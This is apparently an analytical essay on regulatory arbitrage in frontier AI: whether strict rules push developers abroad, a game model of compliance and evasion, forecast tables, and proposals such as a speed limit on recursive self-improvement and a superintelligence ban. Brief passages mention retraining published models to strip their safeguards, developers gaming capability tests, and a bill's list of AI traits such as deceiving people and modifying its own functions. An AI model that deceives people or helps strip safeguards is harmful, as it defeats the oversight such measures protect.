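The warning that strict rules can drive developers abroad is more serious for AI than it was for tokens. If an AI developer leaves, it continues its work under weaker rules. The strict country loses the tax revenue, the expertise and the right to inspect, while its people remain exposed to whatever the developer builds.

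However, the warning combines two predictions. The first is that companies will move. OpenAI still sells in Europe and signed the EU's code of practice, and a company has good reason to threaten to leave whether or not it would. The second is that companies will stay, slow down and lose to rivals in countries without the rules. This is harder to dismiss and doesn't require anyone to relocate. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. He wants stricter laws but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

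Abiri replies that deregulation would not deliver what its supporters promise:

- A lead does not last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
- Good rules cost little and can help companies, because clear duties reduce uncertainty.
- Countries that race without safeguards end up less secure, since dangerous capabilities soon spread to their adversaries.

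On the first point, a lead that lasts a few months is a poor reward for giving up safety rules, but such short leads also mean that a country that slows down alone could soon fall behind. On the second, Abiri cites a review of research on environmental regulation that found the regulation's effects on competitiveness were generally small. Factories are a fair comparison for data centres, since both are expensive to move, but a poor one for a company's registration. The third point is the strongest, because it applies even to a country that wins the race.

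### Offshore AI and the points of control

In *Offshore*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) argues that AI companies will copy offshore finance. In his example, a firm wants to sell AI-written disinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country. A Bermuda holding company licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm and runs it in a rented Brazilian data centre. It buys its training data from a country with weak privacy law and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Each country sees only one legal-looking part of the business.

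Nussbaum also points to shipping, where owners register ships in Panama and Liberia to avoid safety and labour rules, even though ships are huge and easy to track. If owners can do that with ships, it should be easier with software. But a ship has to dock somewhere, and the port's government can inspect it. The Bermuda company also has to deliver its disinformation to a party whose own government can prosecute it. Finding out who produced the material is harder.

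Werbach (2023), in *Digital Asset Regulation*, thinks claims that regulation is impossible or bound to damage the market are generally overblown, based on the history of the internet and cryptocurrency. In 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that controlling the internet in China would be like nailing Jello to the wall, but China then built a national filter. Werbach says most blockchain systems that call themselves decentralised still have intermediaries and points of central control.

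The token cases support Werbach, since American authorities reached Telegram through its unissued tokens and Binance through its American customers. Frontier AI offers regulators even more points of control, including chip suppliers, data centres and cloud companies. But these gatekeepers help only if a government is willing to use them, and a model may have no gatekeeper once its developer has published the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that controls on running a model become weaker when people run it on their own hardware, and that anyone who retrains a published model can remove its built-in safeguards.

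Nussbaum and Werbach are therefore largely right about different companies. Nussbaum acknowledges that the best models belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, and expects trouble once such models reach smaller, less constrained firms.

### A model of the regulator and the company

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024), in *AI Regulation*, treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. Lancieri and colleagues describe the game inside one country as a sequence of moves:

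1. The government decides whether to regulate. If it does not, the outcome is **no local regulation**.
2. If it does, each company decides whether to comply or evade. If companies comply, the outcome is **local adaptation**.
3. If a company evades, the government decides whether to step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. If it tolerates the evasion, the outcome is **partial evasion**, in which some companies follow the rules and others do not.
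4. A company that finds the rules or their enforcement too costly can leave, and the outcome is **market withdrawal**.

An example with invented numbers shows why size matters. Suppose a country's market is worth 100 to a large company, compliance costs 30 and evasion costs 5. The company keeps 70 if it complies from the start. If it evades, it keeps 95 if the government tolerates this, but only 25 if the government steps up enforcement, because it then pays a fine of 40 and has to comply anyway. Evasion therefore has the higher expected return only if the chance of enforcement is below about 36 per cent.

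For a small company, the same market might be worth 20, less than the cost of compliance. If the company has no assets in the country, the government cannot collect a fine and can only ask gatekeepers to cut it off. If the company evades the rules, it gains 15 without enforcement and loses 5 with it. Evasion is therefore profitable on average if the chance of enforcement is below 75 per cent.

So far Europe roughly fits this pattern. Most large developers signed the code of practice, while OpenEvidence, a much smaller company, left.

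Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results when several countries regulate at once. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, or they may agree on common ones. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as in the Brussels effect. Or rules may diverge so far that companies must build separate products or abandon some markets. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules for computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefits are clear.

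Lancieri and colleagues' account has two gaps for forecasting relocation. Its four moves leave out supplier countries, which can block a company's escape even if the regulating country does nothing. It also describes withdrawal as protecting a country's citizens while depriving them of good products, but withdrawal doesn't protect them from a model that can harm people who are not its customers.

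### Five activities, two kinds of developer

The first forecast covers the five largest American frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The predictions run to the end of 2028.

| Activity | Cost of moving | Who could still reach it | Closest case | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Low | Origin country, through staff and data centres | Block.one in the Cayman Islands | None of the five moves its parent company's registration out of the United States |
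| Research staff | High | Origin country, through founders and citizens | Manus | None of the five has most of its researchers abroad |
| Training | Very high | Supplier country, through chips | Alibaba and ByteDance in South-east Asia | If the US passes a strict law on training, none of the five moves the training of its best model abroad within 18 months |
| Service to users | Very low | Buyer country | Siri AI in the EU | At least one withholds another product from the EU, but none withdraws its main model |
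| Release of weights | Almost nothing | Origin country, before release only | Free TON, which others launched after Telegram gave up | If a government orders a developer to withdraw published weights, copies are still available a year later |

These companies could change their legal seat easily, but doing so would achieve little. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes that since 2022 Delaware companies have needed only a simple majority of shareholders to move their registration elsewhere, and that Tesla and SpaceX have moved theirs to Texas. Both remained under American federal law. Even moving to another country would not exempt a company from a safety rule that covered models it trained or sold in the United States.

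A tax on shares might affect relocation differently from a rule on training, because a company's place of registration matters more for the tax. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that analysts warned this would lead to offshoring. The prediction about legal seats would be most likely to fail if that bill became law.

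The training prediction depends on how fast a company could build data centres abroad and on American chip licences. An American developer that already had large sites abroad could move sooner, so an increase in American developers' construction abroad before a strict law took effect would be an early sign that the prediction was wrong.

Small developers have fewer ties to any country. Many of them adapt other companies' models instead of training their own.

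| Activity | Cost of moving | Who could still reach it | Closest case | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Paperwork and small fees | Buyer countries, through gatekeepers | Leverj in the Seychelles | Of the first ten companies that the EU penalises over AI that makes sexual images without consent, at least half are registered outside the EU |
| Research staff | Moderate | Host country | Token firms leaving Singapore in 2025 | The next Chinese-founded AI company that an American buyer acquires for over $1 billion has worked outside China from the start |
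| Training | Low, by renting | Supplier and host countries | The engineers who flew hard drives to Malaysia | BIS penalises at least one company for splitting a large rental into parts below its limit |
| Service to users | Low | Buyer countries, through gatekeepers | OpenEvidence | More small companies than large ones announce that they are leaving the EU because of the AI Act |
| Release of weights | Almost nothing | Countries where hosting platforms are based | Free TON | Someone publishes a version of each leading open model without its safeguards within a month of release |

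The prediction about Chinese founders is the least certain in the two tables because a single sale would decide whether it is right. The prediction about altered open models is the most certain.

Small developers may also not need to relocate. Ansari notes that a developer can improve a smaller model's results by running it many times on each problem, and gives an illustration in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁶. The smaller model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so its developer could avoid the strictest duties without moving.

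### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

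Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. It also delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The gap between 14 days and 60 supports part of the industry's warning, since even a company that wants the rule will not go that far alone. It does not show that companies would move abroad if the rule bound all of them.

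A speed limit on a company's internal use of new models would be hard to enforce from outside the company. Internal use has no customers, so buyer countries would have no sale to regulate. The company could copy a new model to a data centre in Malaysia and use it there to develop the next one. The law would therefore have to apply to the company and its subsidiaries wherever they operate, as American chip rules apply to companies with a Chinese parent. It would also have to stop the company from lending the model to a friendly foreign firm for 60 days.

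Amodei's other proposals would make this easier to check. Parekh reports that they include outside evaluators with employee-like access and a government power to stop an internal training run. Amodei also now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do over limits on computing power. These thresholds reduce the scope for arbitrage because training on rented computers in another country doesn't change what a model can do. But tests of ability are less exact than counts of arithmetic operations, and a developer might learn to game them.

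How much the wait would weaken a company's position against China would depend on how often it applied. A company that released two such models a year would wait four to six months in total, which could use up a six-month lead. The loss would be smaller than that, because staff could keep working, older models could stay in use, and the new model could still be used for safety research. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China and, in the September essay, proposed coordination with other democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

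On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with no government to enforce them. A company would not need to relocate to escape such limits, because it could stop following them.

### The Sanders and Casar ban

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a much stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The ban would also cover "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, help design weapons or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI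 ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The number of companies with a reason to leave would depend on how the ban defined superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If courts agreed, companies could lawfully keep their current products only by leaving. A limit on the speed of AI development would give companies much less reason to leave, because they could keep their business and wait. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would threaten fewer existing products.

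The penalties would reach people more reliably than companies. A company could face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. An American government cannot cancel a Cayman Islands charter, though it can stop the company from doing business in the United States. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Moving the company abroad might not keep its founder out of an American court, as with Zhao.

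The bill would also use export controls to prevent superintelligence in other countries. Sanders had proposed a stricter version in March. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, energy bills and the environment. Because a halt alone would send construction abroad, Sanders added a ban on exporting AI chips to any country without comparable laws.

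This would block the obvious way to avoid the rules, but it could also stop exports of American AI chips to almost every country. A country could receive the chips only if its laws provided for government approval of AI products, shared profits and union jobs in data centres, and few countries, if any, seem to have all of these. Foreign governments would then have a strong reason to back other chipmakers.

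None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Associated Press said the ban was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

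### If the strict country is the United States

The EU has few frontier developers and regulates AI mainly as a buyer. The five companies in the first table come from the United States, which also licenses the most advanced chips and is one of the largest markets for AI.

An American developer that wanted to escape a strict US law would have to move its researchers, replace its data centres and find investors willing to follow. Once it was no longer an American company, its suppliers would need licences to send chips to countries such as Malaysia, and its sales to Americans would still be subject to US law. China is the only country with a large alternative supply of chips, and a developer that moved there would probably lose most of its American customers and investors.

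The government could also restrict what Americans do for foreign employers. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced that January, would bar Americans from helping to advance AI in China. A similar rule could cover work for a company that had moved to avoid an American safety law. Sanders and Casar do not explain in their summary whether their ban would apply to American researchers abroad.

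So far, the United States has been closer to a haven than a strict regulator. Lancieri and colleagues interpreted President Trump's January 2025 order, which withdrew earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to the United States. A strict US law would remove the haven with the best supply of chips, capital and specialists. Malaysia or the Gulf states could take some of the business, but only with American chips.

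The larger risk is that Chinese rivals would carry on under their own government's rules while American companies waited. The United States could slow them through chip controls but could not inspect them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is weaker against a 60-day wait than against an indefinite pause, because the shorter wait would give up a limited part of the American lead.

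The United States may also lose some control over its own AI developers. Inference Magazine argues that as AI takes over more cognitive work, companies will depend less on where skilled people live. According to The Straits Times, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If AI eventually did most of the research, a developer could leave with a small team and a copy of its model. It would still need chips, and the American government could stop it by refusing to license them, but only as long as no other country made chips nearly as good.
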